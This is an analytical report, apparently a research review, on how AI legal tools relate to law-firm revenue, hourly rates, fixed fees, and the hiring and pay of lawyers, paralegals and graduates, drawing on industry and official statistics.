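Zhang and colleagues report that the Am Law 100, the 100 American law firms with the highest revenue, increased their revenue by 13.0 per cent in 2025. At the 50 of these firms in Thomson Reuters' sample, hours rose by 0.1 per cent and worked rates (the hourly rates clients agree to pay, before any write-offs) rose by about 9 per cent. Together, these increases account for only about 9 of the 13 percentage points. Unlike the figures for hours and rates, the revenue figure covers all 100 firms and includes fixed fees and foreign offices.

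Hours at midsize firms, which rank below the top 200, rose by nearly 5 per cent in the second half of 2025. Lawyers' average list rate passed $1,000 an hour at the Am Law 100 that year, compared with about $600 at other firms. Thomson Reuters concludes that clients were moving routine and moderately complex matters to cheaper firms.

Hours and rates have kept rising at law firms of all sizes, according to quarterly figures in Thomson Reuters' *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) and Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026).

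| Period, compared with a year earlier | Hours | Worked rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 as a whole | +1.9% | +7.3% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +3.3% | +7.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | +2.7% | +7.0% |

In the second quarter of 2026, law-firm hours were on course for their strongest year since 2021 and rates again rose steeply, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026). The January report had forecast that hours would be falling by mid-year.

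A Wells Fargo survey of more than 140 firms, including 69 of the top 100, found even faster growth, with revenue up 12.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that hours rose by 4.8 per cent, which implies that revenue per hour rose by about 7 per cent. But the value of work that clients had not yet paid for grew faster than revenue, by 17.7 per cent, and firms took longer to collect payment. They may write off some of that work.

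The midsize firms' advantage had ended by the first quarter of 2026, when their hours grew more slowly than those of the top 200. This happened even though midsize firms had slowed their rate increases to 5.3 per cent, while the Am Law 100 raised rates by 9.8 per cent. If clients were still moving work to cheaper firms, other demand at the large firms more than offset the loss.

Total hours can't show how much time AI saved, because demand was growing for other reasons. Tariffs and changes in regulation sent clients to their lawyers in 2025, and part of the growth in 2026 came from building and financing data centres for AI. If the number of matters rose by 8 per cent while AI cut the hours on each by 5 per cent, total hours would still rise by 2.6 per cent. Total hours would rise by the same amount if matters rose by 2.6 per cent and AI saved no time.

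Rates also drove firms' growth long before generative AI. Thomson Reuters' *Law firm rates in 2026* (2025) found that since 2006 hours had risen by only 6 per cent, and worked rates by 122 per cent. It attributes the slow growth in hours to greater efficiency, though clients doing more work in-house would have had the same effect. The shift of work to cheaper firms was already prominent in 2022, before generative AI was widely available.

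### Why losing work can raise a firm's price

Zhang and colleagues show how competition, which usually lowers prices, could raise them at an expensive firm. In their model, some of the firm's clients would leave over a small price increase and others would stay. If AI makes cheaper firms better, the price-sensitive clients leave first. The remaining clients care less about price, so the expensive firm can charge more.

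In the simplest case, where the expensive firm does not use AI itself, its most profitable price is

price = cost + 1 / average price sensitivity

Price sensitivity is the fraction of work the firm loses for each extra dollar it charges, averaged over all its work. Suppose an hour costs the firm $400, and a $10 increase in the rate drives away about 1 per cent of its less sensitive work and 3 per cent of its more sensitive work. If the firm has equal amounts of each, the average loss is 2 per cent for $10, or 0.002 per dollar. The best markup is then 1/0.002 = $500, so the best rate is $900.

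If cheaper firms improve until only a fifth of the firm's remaining work is of the more sensitive kind, the average sensitivity falls to 0.0014 and the best rate rises to about $1,114. But if the firm started with 100 hours, it now has about 50, because competitors have taken most of its sensitive work and its own higher rate has driven away some of its other work. The higher rate offsets only part of this loss, so profit before fixed costs falls from $50,000 to about $36,000.

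The model only partly explains 2025. In the model, better competitors reduce an expensive firm's profit unless the whole market grows or something else changes. Yet profit per lawyer at the Am Law 100 was 53.7 per cent higher than in 2019, a larger increase than at smaller firms. Private equity deals, on which the largest firms have been concentrating, may have provided the market growth.

The prediction also depends on clients who allow AI being more price-sensitive than those who forbid it. Zhang and colleagues assume this and say it still needs testing. If the expensive firm adopts AI too, its costs fall and its service improves, so its best price could rise or fall.

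### How averages mislead

A firm's average hourly rate can rise without any change in its prices. Suppose a firm bills 50 hours at $1,000 and 50 at $600, for an average of $800. If it loses 25 of the $600 hours, the average rises to $867, while revenue falls from $80,000 to $65,000. Someone who saw only the average could mistake this for an 8 per cent price increase.

Conversely, a client's average hourly rate can fall even when its law firms raise theirs. Suppose a company buys 100 hours from a firm that charges $1,000 an hour. The next year that firm raises its rate to $1,070, and a cheaper firm raises its rate from $600 to $642. If the company moves 30 of the 100 hours to the cheaper firm, it pays an average of $942 an hour. Both firms have raised their rates by 7 per cent, but the client pays 6 per cent less per hour.

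According to Thomson Reuters, law firms' worked rates rose by 7.4 per cent on average in the first half of 2025, yet clients with annual revenue above $10 billion paid 12.2 per cent less for an hour of a partner's time and 7.0 per cent less for an associate's. Clients with revenue below $500 million paid 2.3 per cent more for partners. The biggest companies use many firms and can shift work between them most easily, which probably explains the difference.

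Not all the data show work moving to cheaper firms. LexisNexis (2026), which sells companies software for managing legal bills, reported that the largest firms took a larger share of its customers' legal spending in 2025. Rising rates could increase a firm's share of spending even as it loses hours. But Thomson Reuters found that fees grew at least as fast at smaller firms as at the Am Law 100, so the two sources conflict. They cover different clients and define large firms differently.

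ComplexDiscovery's *One Benchmark, Three Directions* (2026) reports that associates' average rate at firms ranked 151 to 200 fell from $434 an hour to $390, mostly in corporate and real estate work. In the same data, rates for corporate work overall rose by 9.9 per cent. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer (2026), whose database holds more than $230 billion in legal invoices. The drop of about 10 per cent could mean that AI is making routine associate work cheaper, but it could also mean that those firms put more junior associates on the work.

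A change in the mix of work or lawyers probably doesn't fully explain the rise in average rates at the largest firms. In early 2026 their list prices were rising even faster than their worked rates. Firms set list prices for each lawyer, not for each matter, so a change in the kind of work would not by itself raise those prices, though a change in which lawyers do the work could raise the average.

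### Hours by practice area

If AI were reducing demand for lawyers, billed hours should have fallen most in the fields where AI performs best. For each field, Zhang and colleagues compared billed hours at large firms with the share of criteria on Harvey's benchmark that one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, met.

| Practice area | Criteria met by AI | Hours in 2022 (2019 = 100) | Hours in 2025 (2019 = 100) |
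|---|---|---|---|
| Patent litigation | 85.7% | 88 | 85 |
| Patent applications | 85.7% | 97 | 96 |
| Tax | 83.9% | 95 | 93 |
| Other litigation | 82.4% | 99 | 108 |
| Bankruptcy | 81.9% | 86 | 90 |
| Corporate | 81.3% | 105 | 109 |
| Employment | 80.9% | 100 | 106 |
| Real estate | 80.2% | 104 | 102 |

In the three fields where AI scores highest, hours were falling faster before 2022 than after it, so the later fall is weak evidence that AI reduced them. Patent litigation hours fell by 12 per cent in the three years to 2022 and by about 3 per cent in the next three. Tax hours fell by 5 per cent and then by about 3 per cent. Across the eight fields, AI scores are more closely related to hours in 2022 than to the change since then, and a model released in 2026 can't have affected hours in 2022.

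The comparison could easily miss a real effect, because the scores differ by less than six points and both patent fields have the same score. The order is also different on another test, ContractBench, which the researchers' employer helped to build. AI did best there on commercial leases, though real estate has the lowest score in the table. An AI system may be good at reviewing a lease and poor at financing a building, so a single score for real estate is a poor guide to which hours AI could replace.

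More recent figures show no collapse in any field. In the first quarter of 2026, hours rose 4.4 per cent in mergers and acquisitions and 1.1 per cent in tax, and did not change in intellectual property. Through the third quarter, tax hours recovered, intellectual property stayed roughly flat, and litigation and employment work remained strong.

### Which firms use AI most

Firms that earn less per lawyer seem to have gone further in adopting AI. The careers guide Chambers Associate sorted 64 firms into four tiers by AI integration, using surveys of their associates. Zhang and colleagues matched 41 of the firms to financial data for 2024. Firms in the top tier averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the bottom tier.

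That fits their model, in which a firm that competes for price-sensitive work has more reason to cut costs. A firm that handles mainly billion-dollar disputes may gain less from AI, particularly if its clients forbid its use on those matters. The correlation is weak, however (0.32), and firm size may explain part of it. Top-tier firms averaged 2,030 lawyers and bottom-tier firms 1,410, so the top tier could spread the cost of AI systems over more people.

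By contrast, spending on technology and knowledge management per lawyer grew by 8.4 per cent at Am Law 100 firms and by 6.2 per cent at midsize firms in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The two findings need not conflict, because a firm can buy AI systems that its lawyers seldom use on client work. Neither spending nor associates' ratings measure that use directly.

### Discounts and fixed fees

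Clients have negotiated larger discounts, but often from list prices that were rising faster. If a firm lists an hour at $1,000 and gives a 10 per cent discount, the client pays $900. If it raises the list price to $1,120 the next year and the discount to 12 per cent, the client pays $986, nearly 10 per cent more. In the first quarter of 2026, the Thomson Reuters Institute found large firms following this pattern. Midsize firms had done the reverse for two years, raising what clients paid faster than their list prices.

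Few clients directly ask for a share of the savings from AI. In surveys that Thomson Reuters cites, more than 80 per cent of senior in-house lawyers did not require their outside firms to use AI, and most clients did not know whether or how their firms used it. A client who doesn't know that AI has cut a task from ten hours to six can't easily object to a higher hourly rate.

A fixed fee would let the client and the firm agree in advance how to divide the saving. For the $6,000 task, a fee of $4,800 would save the client $1,200 and earn the firm $800 an hour for six hours of work. In client interviews, Thomson Reuters found that each side was waiting for the other to act first. Corporate legal departments wanted firms to propose new kinds of fee, while firms complained that clients would divide any fixed price by the estimated hours and compare the result with last year's rate. A client who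 did that with the $4,800 fee would find that the hourly rate had risen by a third.

Small and midsized American firms have not moved towards fixed fees either. In the billing data Ambrogi reports, firms that bill only by the hour outnumber those that charge only fixed fees by nearly five to one, and fixed fees became less common over the past year. If many of these firms were using fixed fees to keep the savings from AI, such fees should have become more common. In Britain, fixed fees and fees based on the value of the work cover a growing share of legal work, according to LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026).

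### Firms built around AI

Some new firms don't bill by the hour. Garfield.Law, an English firm that the solicitors' regulator authorised in 2025, uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. When it opened, it charged from £2 for a letter reminding a customer to pay (equal to 24 seconds of a solicitor's time at £300 an hour) and £50 for filing documents such as a claim form.

But Garfield isn't necessarily taking fees from other firms. A plumber owed £400 would probably not have paid a solicitor to write the letter, so most of Garfield's customers may be people who would otherwise have written it themselves or given up. Its prices are better evidence of how cheap routine legal documents can become than of what a large company will pay for advice.

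Crosby, the American company that helped to build RedlineBench, competes more directly with ordinary law firms. It reviews commercial contracts with AI and lawyers, and charges by the document. A firm that charges this way bears the cost when a contract turns out to be difficult. If nine contracts in ten take a lawyer half an hour and the tenth takes six hours of negotiation, the average is just over an hour, twice the time for a typical contract. The firm has to base its price on that average, so it has a reason to refuse unusual contracts, which would leave the hardest ones to firms that charge by the hour.

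### Who has kept the savings

So far, law firms appear to have kept more of the savings from AI than their clients have. Profits at the average firm in Thomson Reuters' sample rose by 13 per cent in 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 profit per lawyer was growing faster than revenue per lawyer. Clients have saved money mainly by moving work to cheaper firms, which they were doing before AI. Some of the gain has gone to suppliers and staff, as technology spending rose by 9.7 per cent in 2025 and firms paid their associates more. But higher rates and strong demand could have produced these profits without AI, and no published figures separate their effect from AI's.

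Researchers would need records of individual matters to separate them. Suppose reviewing a type of lease took ten hours at $600 an hour in 2022 and takes six hours at $700 in 2026, so the bill has fallen from $6,000 to $4,200. The four hours saved were worth $2,400 at the old rate, and the bill fell by $1,800, which suggests that the client received three-quarters of the saving and the firm a quarter. But if the rate would have risen to $700 without AI, the review would have cost $7,000, and the client received the whole saving of $2,800.

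Lease reviews on which clients forbid AI could show what would have happened to the rate without it. Researchers would need to know, for each matter, whether the lawyers used AI, how many hours each lawyer recorded, and what the client agreed to pay and actually paid. They would also have to compare leases of similar value, because clients may be more likely to forbid AI when more money is at stake. If a client had moved the work from another firm, researchers would need that firm's earlier bills to avoid mistaking a saving from changing firms for a saving from AI. Companies that manage legal invoices already hold much of this information, but invoices don't usually record whether AI wrote the first draft.

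## Employment and pay of lawyers and other professionals

Law firms have so far kept hiring, though they could have employed fewer people and kept their extra revenue for partners. The American legal-services industry had 1,245,200 jobs in July 2026, 1.8 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Mehta's *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*. The total had grown by more than 7 per cent in the five years to May, according to Above the Law, and it reached a record in October, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*.

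That total includes secretaries, technical staff and everyone else on the industry's payroll. In 2024 lawyers held only about 440,000 of the jobs and paralegals about 280,000, so the total can rise while one of these groups shrinks. Statisticians also revise the total, so comparing figures from different releases can exaggerate growth. Mehta's figures imply 1.2235 million jobs in July 2025, which is more than the supposed record of 1.2081 million for December 2025 in Brown (2026), *Hiring for Legal Jobs Is Setting Records. Will the Surge Continue?*.

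### Official figures for lawyers and paralegals

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes separate figures for lawyers and for paralegals.

| Occupation in the United States | Jobs, 2024 | Projected change, 2024–34 | Median pay, May 2024 | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 864,800 | +4% | $151,160 | $159,670 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 376,200 | 0% | $61,010 | $62,890 |

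Lawyers' median pay rose by 5.6 per cent in a year and paralegals' by 3.1 per cent, compared with 3.0 per cent for all occupations. These figures exclude the self-employed and the partners of unincorporated firms, who would gain most if AI made senior expertise more valuable. The survey pools responses collected over three years, so a sudden change would show up in the figures only gradually.

Median pay for all legal occupations rose by only 2.5 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, less than for either lawyers or paralegals. That can happen when employment grows faster in the lower-paid occupations than in the higher-paid ones. The number of paralegals does seem to have grown. Wagedex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*, which reproduces the official data, lists 392,880 in May 2025, not counting the self-employed. The bureau had projected only 376,800 for 2034. The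 two counts use different methods, so the gap may not be real growth, but there is no sign yet of a decline.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects steady demand for lawyers, although it thinks price competition may lead firms to change how they staff projects. Its *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* gives AI as a reason to expect little growth for paralegals, because AI makes research and document preparation faster.

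Even with no growth, the bureau expects 39,300 openings for paralegals each year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. These openings equal about 10 per cent of all paralegal jobs, compared with less than 4 per cent for lawyers. Firms could therefore cut the number of paralegals quickly without dismissing anyone. If they filled nine out of ten openings, the occupation would shrink by about 10 per cent in a decade.

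Newer projections for 2025 to 2035 show legal occupations as a group growing about as fast as the average of 3.5 per cent. However, these projections are weak evidence about AI because they assume that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster.

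The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its projections for AI where it sees convincing evidence. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists legal services among the areas where it expects most of the changes. In August 2026, the bureau also began sorting occupations into four categories of AI exposure. But the theoretical scores behind these categories assume AI no more capable than in mid-2023, according to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Legal agents came into wide use about three years later. The categories only rank occupations against one another, so a "very high" rating does not mean that AI can do most of an occupation's work.

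### New graduates and associates' pay

Americans who graduated from law school in 2025 found jobs at close to the record rate set by the class of 2024. Law360's *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires* reports that large law firms hired more 2025 graduates than any other kind of employer did, while federal government hiring fell significantly. Brown reports that 82.2 per cent of the 2024 class had found jobs that require admission to the bar and 4.7 per cent were unemployed.

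These figures are weak evidence of how firms have responded to AI agents, because large firms recruit about two years ahead. They usually hire students for a summer programme and then offer most of them permanent jobs. Most of the class of 2025 who joined large firms would have won their summer places in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. If firms cut summer recruitment in 2026, the effect would appear mainly in the class of 2028, whose employment figures should come out in 2029. Mehta already describes the picture as less straightforward for new lawyers hoping to start at the largest firms.

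Pay for these jobs has risen. In 2026 the New York firm Milbank announced a scale of $235,000 to $455,000 for associates, depending on seniority, and other firms said they would match it, according to Above the Law. A first-year associate on this scale earns 47 per cent more than the median American lawyer did in May 2025.

The scale that large firms adopted in late 2023 ran from $225,000 to $435,000. Pay at both ends has since risen by between 4 and 5 per cent, and the most senior associates still earn just over 1.9 times as much as the newest. If AI had made junior associates' work less valuable, firms might have raised only senior pay, but the effect would probably show up first in how many juniors they hire, because large firms copy one another's scales and pay associates of the same seniority alike.

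Associates' pay has also risen more slowly than their billing rates. At Am Law 100 firms, the rates that clients agreed to pay rose by about 9 per cent in 2025 alone. If associates bill as many hours as before, a firm makes more profit on each one than it did in 2023, so it has little reason to hire fewer.

Brown reports that staff numbers at the firms in Thomson Reuters' sample grew by nearly 3 per cent in 2025, while billed hours grew by 1.9 per cent. Billed hours per person therefore fell by about 1 per cent. Spending on salaries rose by 8.2 per cent, or about 5 per cent per person. A firm that expects AI to do much of its work would have less reason to increase its staff faster than its billed hours. But it might also be hiring for expected growth, or adding technical staff who do not bill.

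### Lawyers who work for clients

If AI lets companies do more of their own legal work, lawyers might move from law firms to corporate legal departments. Zhang and colleagues looked for this shift in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. They calculated the share of lawyers employed in the private sector whose employers were outside the legal-services industry, excluding partners and the self-employed.

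| Year | In-house share of privately employed US lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 22.8% |
| 2019 | 28.7% |
| 2024 | 29.0% |

Nearly all of the increase came before generative AI, much of it between 2013 and 2016. Part of it may not be real, because the survey changed its industry codes in 2013. During the 2010s, in-house employment grew by 5.5 per cent a year and law-firm employment by 1.6 per cent. By 2024, there were 13.6 per cent fewer in-house lawyers and 4.1 per cent more law-firm lawyers than there would have been if those trends had continued.

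The researchers' comparison within states implies that the number of in-house lawyers for each law-firm lawyer rose by about 10 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Starting from 2022 exaggerates the shift towards in-house work, because law firms had hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, which temporarily lowered the in-house share. Measured from 2019, the ratio rose by only about 4 per cent.

Even that estimate is imprecise, because the survey averages only 38 in-house lawyers per state per year. The result is consistent with anything from a 6 per cent fall to a 14 per cent rise. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right to say there is no clear acceleration, but they could have missed a moderate one.

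They also checked whether in-house employment grew faster in industries where more businesses use AI, and found no relation across 19 industries. This test could easily miss an effect, because a retailer whose marketing department writes advertisements with AI counts as an AI user even if its lawyers never use it.

The data also end in 2024, before most companies could buy a legal agent. Brown reports that recruiters described strong demand for in-house lawyers in 2025, partly because companies wanted to save money by doing more legal work themselves. In a survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel that year, 59 per cent of companies had seen no clear savings from their outside lawyers' use of AI. These companies have a reason to bring work in-house, but the change will not show up in employment figures if their existing in-house lawyers do the work.

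### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

They first reported such a gap in 2025, using monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, tracked the number of workers of each age in each group, and compared the groups within the same firm. If a bank cut its whole staff by 5 per cent, for example, the comparison would exclude that cut and measure only an extra loss among young analysts relative to young branch staff. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not decline similarly. Pay changed much less than employment.

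The 19 per cent gap measures the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs relative to the change in other jobs, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. For example, the gap would be 19 per cent if employment fell by 5 per cent in the most exposed jobs and grew by 17 per cent in the others (0.95 / 1.17 = 0.81). Employers can produce such a gap just by hiring fewer beginners as other young workers leave or move into an older age group.

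Economists disagree about why entry-level hiring has fallen. Iscenko and Millet argue that the cause may be the wider economy instead of AI (cited in Wang, Wei and Wang, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, 2026). American interest rates started to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic then cut back.

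Comparing workers within a firm removes the effect of interest rates only if rates affect all the firm's jobs equally. A software company that postpones new products when rates rise will hire fewer young programmers but may need as many young receptionists as before. Because programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, this would look like an effect of AI. Settling the dispute therefore depends partly on whether the gap also appears in exposed jobs outside technology, and whether it keeps growing as AI improves even when interest rates fall.

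Official bodies in France and Canada reached more cautious conclusions. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but that total employment in those occupations has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

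The French pattern could arise without AI replacing anyone. Suppose a firm of 100 people normally loses 15 a year and hires 15. If the job market weakens and only 10 leave, the firm can hire a third fewer people and stay the same size. Slower turnover would explain the fall in hiring, though not why it was larger in exposed occupations. In Canada, the drop in less exposed jobs suggests a general cause, but AI could still have made the drop larger in some occupations.

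We can learn little about lawyers from this evidence, because hardly any are in the 22-to-25 group. Most American lawyers qualify at 25 or later, after seven years of college and law school. Paralegals typically need only a two-year degree, and analysts at consulting firms often start straight after college. A decline at these ages could therefore affect paralegals and analysts long before it affected associates. To study new lawyers, researchers would need payroll records for people aged about 25 to 30, preferably with job titles, since a paralegal and an associate of the same age may work for the same firm.

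### Fewer jobs or different tasks

Employers can respond to AI by hiring for different jobs or by changing the tasks in the jobs they still offer. Counts of workers show only the first, but Wang and colleagues used job advertisements to measure both. They sampled 9.4 million of the 188 million advertisements that American employers posted online between January 2021 and June 2025. They then used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and classify each task by whether AI could substantially cut the time it takes.

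To see how they separated the two responses, suppose a consulting firm advertises 50 analyst jobs with an exposure of 0.6 and 50 client-manager jobs with an exposure of 0.2, for an average of 0.4. The next year it advertises 40 analyst jobs and 60 client-manager jobs. It also removes some data work from the analyst job, lowering its exposure to 0.5. Average exposure is now 0.32.

Changing only the mix of jobs at the firm would have lowered the average by 0.04, and changing only the analysts' tasks would have lowered it by 0.05. The sum, 0.09, is slightly more than the actual fall of 0.08 because the change in tasks affects fewer analysts when the mix of jobs also changes. Researchers call this difference the interaction.

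Average exposure in the real advertisements fell from the third quarter of 2023 onwards. Changes in the mix of jobs employers offered accounted for 52 per cent of the fall, changes to the tasks within similar jobs for 39.5 per cent, and the interaction between the two for the rest. For senior jobs, changes in the mix accounted for 71 per cent. Employers changed both the mix and the tasks of junior jobs, so beginners may find fewer openings in some occupations and different work in the openings that remain.

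These are shares of a fall in exposure, not of lost jobs. Average exposure also started falling after early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, which fits the argument about interest rates. Job advertisements describe jobs imperfectly, too. An employer may stop listing "drafts reports" because it takes AI-assisted drafting for granted, although the new employee will still be responsible for every report.

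Agents could change what junior lawyers do and learn without changing how many a firm hires. Suppose a firm still hires 50 first-year associates every year but has agents do the contract review that used to fill a third of their time. The associates' work might become more valuable if they spent that time with clients, but might not if they spent it checking the agents' tables. Data from online job advertisements would probably not show either change, because the largest firms recruit mainly from law schools.

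### Differences between occupations

Clerical occupations seem to be shrinking first. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) describes 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople lost the most jobs. The fall would have been larger without medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing fast.

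The official projections in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* show the number of legal secretaries falling by 6 per cent between 2024 and 2034, from 156,300 to 147,300, with the number of paralegals holding steady and the number of lawyers rising. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects the number of accounting clerks to fall and the number of accountants to rise. Its newer projections for the wider sector that includes law, accounting and consulting firms show employment growing by 8.6 per cent by 2035, partly because it expects companies to want advice about AI.

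Translators may be losing both work and income. Wang and colleagues cite several studies of online freelance markets, which generally find that generative AI reduced demand or earnings for tasks such as writing and translation. Freelancers sell one task at a time, so a client who is satisfied with a machine translation can stop buying. A company that employs a translator would have to reorganise or eliminate the job. The effect of AI may therefore appear sooner in freelance markets, but results from these markets overstate the effect on translators with permanent jobs.

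Autor and Thompson's model of expertise predicts either rising pay and fewer workers, as with accounting clerks, or falling pay and more workers, as with inventory clerks.

| Occupation | Number of workers | Pay | Closest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Projected to grow 4% by 2034 | Up 5.6% in a year | Neither clerk |
| Paralegals | Apparently growing, though the projection is flat | Up 3.1% in a year, about the average | Inventory clerks for numbers, but not for pay |
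| Freelance translators | Less demand for their work | Lower earnings in some studies | An occupation that loses most of its tasks |

Lawyers look most like an occupation that has gained tasks. In Autor and Thompson's data, gaining tasks was associated with both higher pay and more jobs. New tariffs, regulations and data centres have given lawyers more work, which could hide any effect of AI on the expertise their work requires. Paralegals' pay fell slightly relative to lawyers', as the model would predict if agents took over contract review and left paralegals with filing. But paralegals' pay kept up with pay in other occupations, and a single year's difference may be noise.

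If software takes over typing and scheduling and leaves legal secretaries to manage deadlines and difficult clients, they could turn out like the accounting clerks, and the pay of those who remain should rise. For freelance translators, translation is itself the expert task, so the model would predict lower pay but also more people entering the work. A fall in demand suggests instead that many clients no longer need a person at all, as happened with telephone operators, whom Autor and Thompson left out of one of their tests.

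It is too early to say with confidence which pattern any of these occupations fits. Autor and Thompson measured changes over 38 years, during which accounting clerks' pay rose by an average of 0.9 per cent a year after inflation and their numbers fell by about 1 per cent a year. A good year for mergers can change lawyers' pay and employment by more than that. AI may change occupations faster than earlier software did, but the latest official pay figures are from May 2025, a year before Anthropic released Claude for Legal. The May 2026 figures should appear in spring 2027, but the survey pools three years of responses, and most of those responses will still date from before firms had legal agents.

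## What employers report, plan and forecast

Official statistics will take years to show how firms respond to AI legal agents, but employers can already describe what they are doing. Some have cited AI when hiring fewer graduates or dismissing support staff, while others have made similar cuts but given different reasons.

### Law firms

MinterEllison, one of Australia's largest law firms, took 72 graduates for 2025–26, down from 104 the year before. Its chief people officer, Rachel Banks, attributed the drop to AI making some of the routine work that graduates start on more efficient, and to demand shifting towards complex matters (Robbie, 2026, *AI is coming for BigLaw grads*). She also said client demand remained strong.

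Four rivals, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Norton Rose Fulbright, Allens and Mallesons, also hired fewer graduates. All four said that AI was not the main reason and pointed to factors such as seasonal variation and earlier over-hiring, according to beSpacific's *Minters breaks the big law silence*. Allens and MinterEllison explained their cuts differently, although both are clients of the same AI supplier, Legora (Neely, 2026, *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes*). By August, Taylor (2026) was describing graduate hiring as "relatively resilient" at many large Australian firms.

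American firms with more than 500 lawyers hired 6,588 new graduates in 2025, 538 (7.5 per cent) fewer than in 2024. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) links this fall to AI. But large firms recruit about two years ahead, so they chose most of these graduates before legal agents were on sale.

Cooley, a large Californian firm, is trying to avoid committing itself so early by keeping half of its graduate roles open for students in their final year of law school. Its chief executive, Rachel Proffitt, says in *Top US Law Firms Hit by Backlash Over ‘Crazy’ Hiring* (2026) that the slower timetable gives firms more flexibility to judge how many juniors they need as AI changes the work. A firm that hires two years ahead has to guess what agents will be able to do by the time its recruits arrive.

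LawFuel reports that Cooley is also recruiting for 14 technology posts at its new AI subsidiary. Cooley and Legora have built a platform that lets startups check confidentiality and contractor agreements without a lawyer, according to Semafor's *New Cooley platform provides AI legal help for startups* (2026). A startup that uses the platform may become a paying client when it needs to raise money or sell itself, so Cooley could gain from giving up some routine work. Other large firms are also investing in both AI and people. Kirkland & Ellis is putting $500 million into AI and has opened offices in Nashville and Tokyo in the past year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Bet on Both AI and Humans, for Now* (2026).

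The largest announced cuts have been to support staff. In February 2026 Baker McKenzie, a global law firm, said it was reviewing its business services to become more efficient and to rethink how it works, "including through our use of AI". The British legal news site RollOnFriday (2026) understood that the firm would cut less than 10 per cent of its business services staff worldwide, and put the number at 600 to 1,000 people in research, marketing, secretarial and other roles. Clifford Chance had cut a tenth of its British business services staff in November 2025, and Freshfields had cited AI when it laid off paralegals.

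Baker McKenzie had another reason to cut support staff. They made up 62.1 per cent of its workforce in 2024, compared with an average of 48.5 per cent at the 100 highest-earning American firms, according to ABA Journal's *Could BigLaw blame AI for staffing cuts?*. The firm had just over 12,000 people in total, so about 7,500 were support staff. To reach the average without losing any lawyers, it would have to cut more than 40 per cent of its support staff. It could therefore have found savings whether or not AI could do their work.

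### Accounting and consulting firms

The Big Four accounting firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, took on 5,400 graduates and apprentices in Britain in 2025, down from 6,500 in 2023. Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* (2025) attributes the fall to a continuing decline in advisory work. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream*, argues that the pandemic's consulting boom gave the firms false hope of double-digit growth.

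PwC's British business hired 1,300 entry-level staff in 2025 instead of 1,500. Its head, Marco Amitrano, wrote that AI was reshaping roles but that the lower numbers reflected a wider slowdown in investment, hiring and deal-making (Fore, 2025, *PwC’s U.K. chief admits he’s cutting back entry-level jobs*). He called the downturn "the single biggest factor", according to People Matters. By October 2026, PwC UK's chief executive expected hiring of young people across the professional services to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, 2026, *PwC chief*). If hiring recovers while AI keeps improving, the downturn will look like a better explanation than AI for the lower numbers.

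PwC seems to be making a more lasting change in the United States. Fore cites internal documents that outline a plan to cut entry-level hiring by almost a third over three years. In August 2026, the firm's American chief executive said it was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*).

Competition for the remaining places has increased. Applications to PwC UK rose 35 per cent in a year, to 60,000 for 2,000 entry-level places, according to The Irish Times' *PwC UK applications jump 35% in graduate jobs drought* (2026). The rise may exaggerate the shortage of jobs, since anxious graduates apply to more employers. The firm has decided not to automate some junior work, so that new staff can develop judgement.

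In Australia, PwC wants half of its 2027 graduate intake in assurance, the division that does audits, to come from outside accounting, citing a shortage of accountants and the demands of AI (PwC Australia, 2026). Autor and Thompson's model predicts that employers will open a job to people with less training when a machine takes over its expert tasks. But a shortage of accountants would lead to the same policy. *Australia Big Four Look Beyond Accountants to AI-Empowered Grads* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that an industry body expects Australia to be 6,000 accountants short by 2030, largely because degrees cost so much.

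### Why an announcement cannot show the cause

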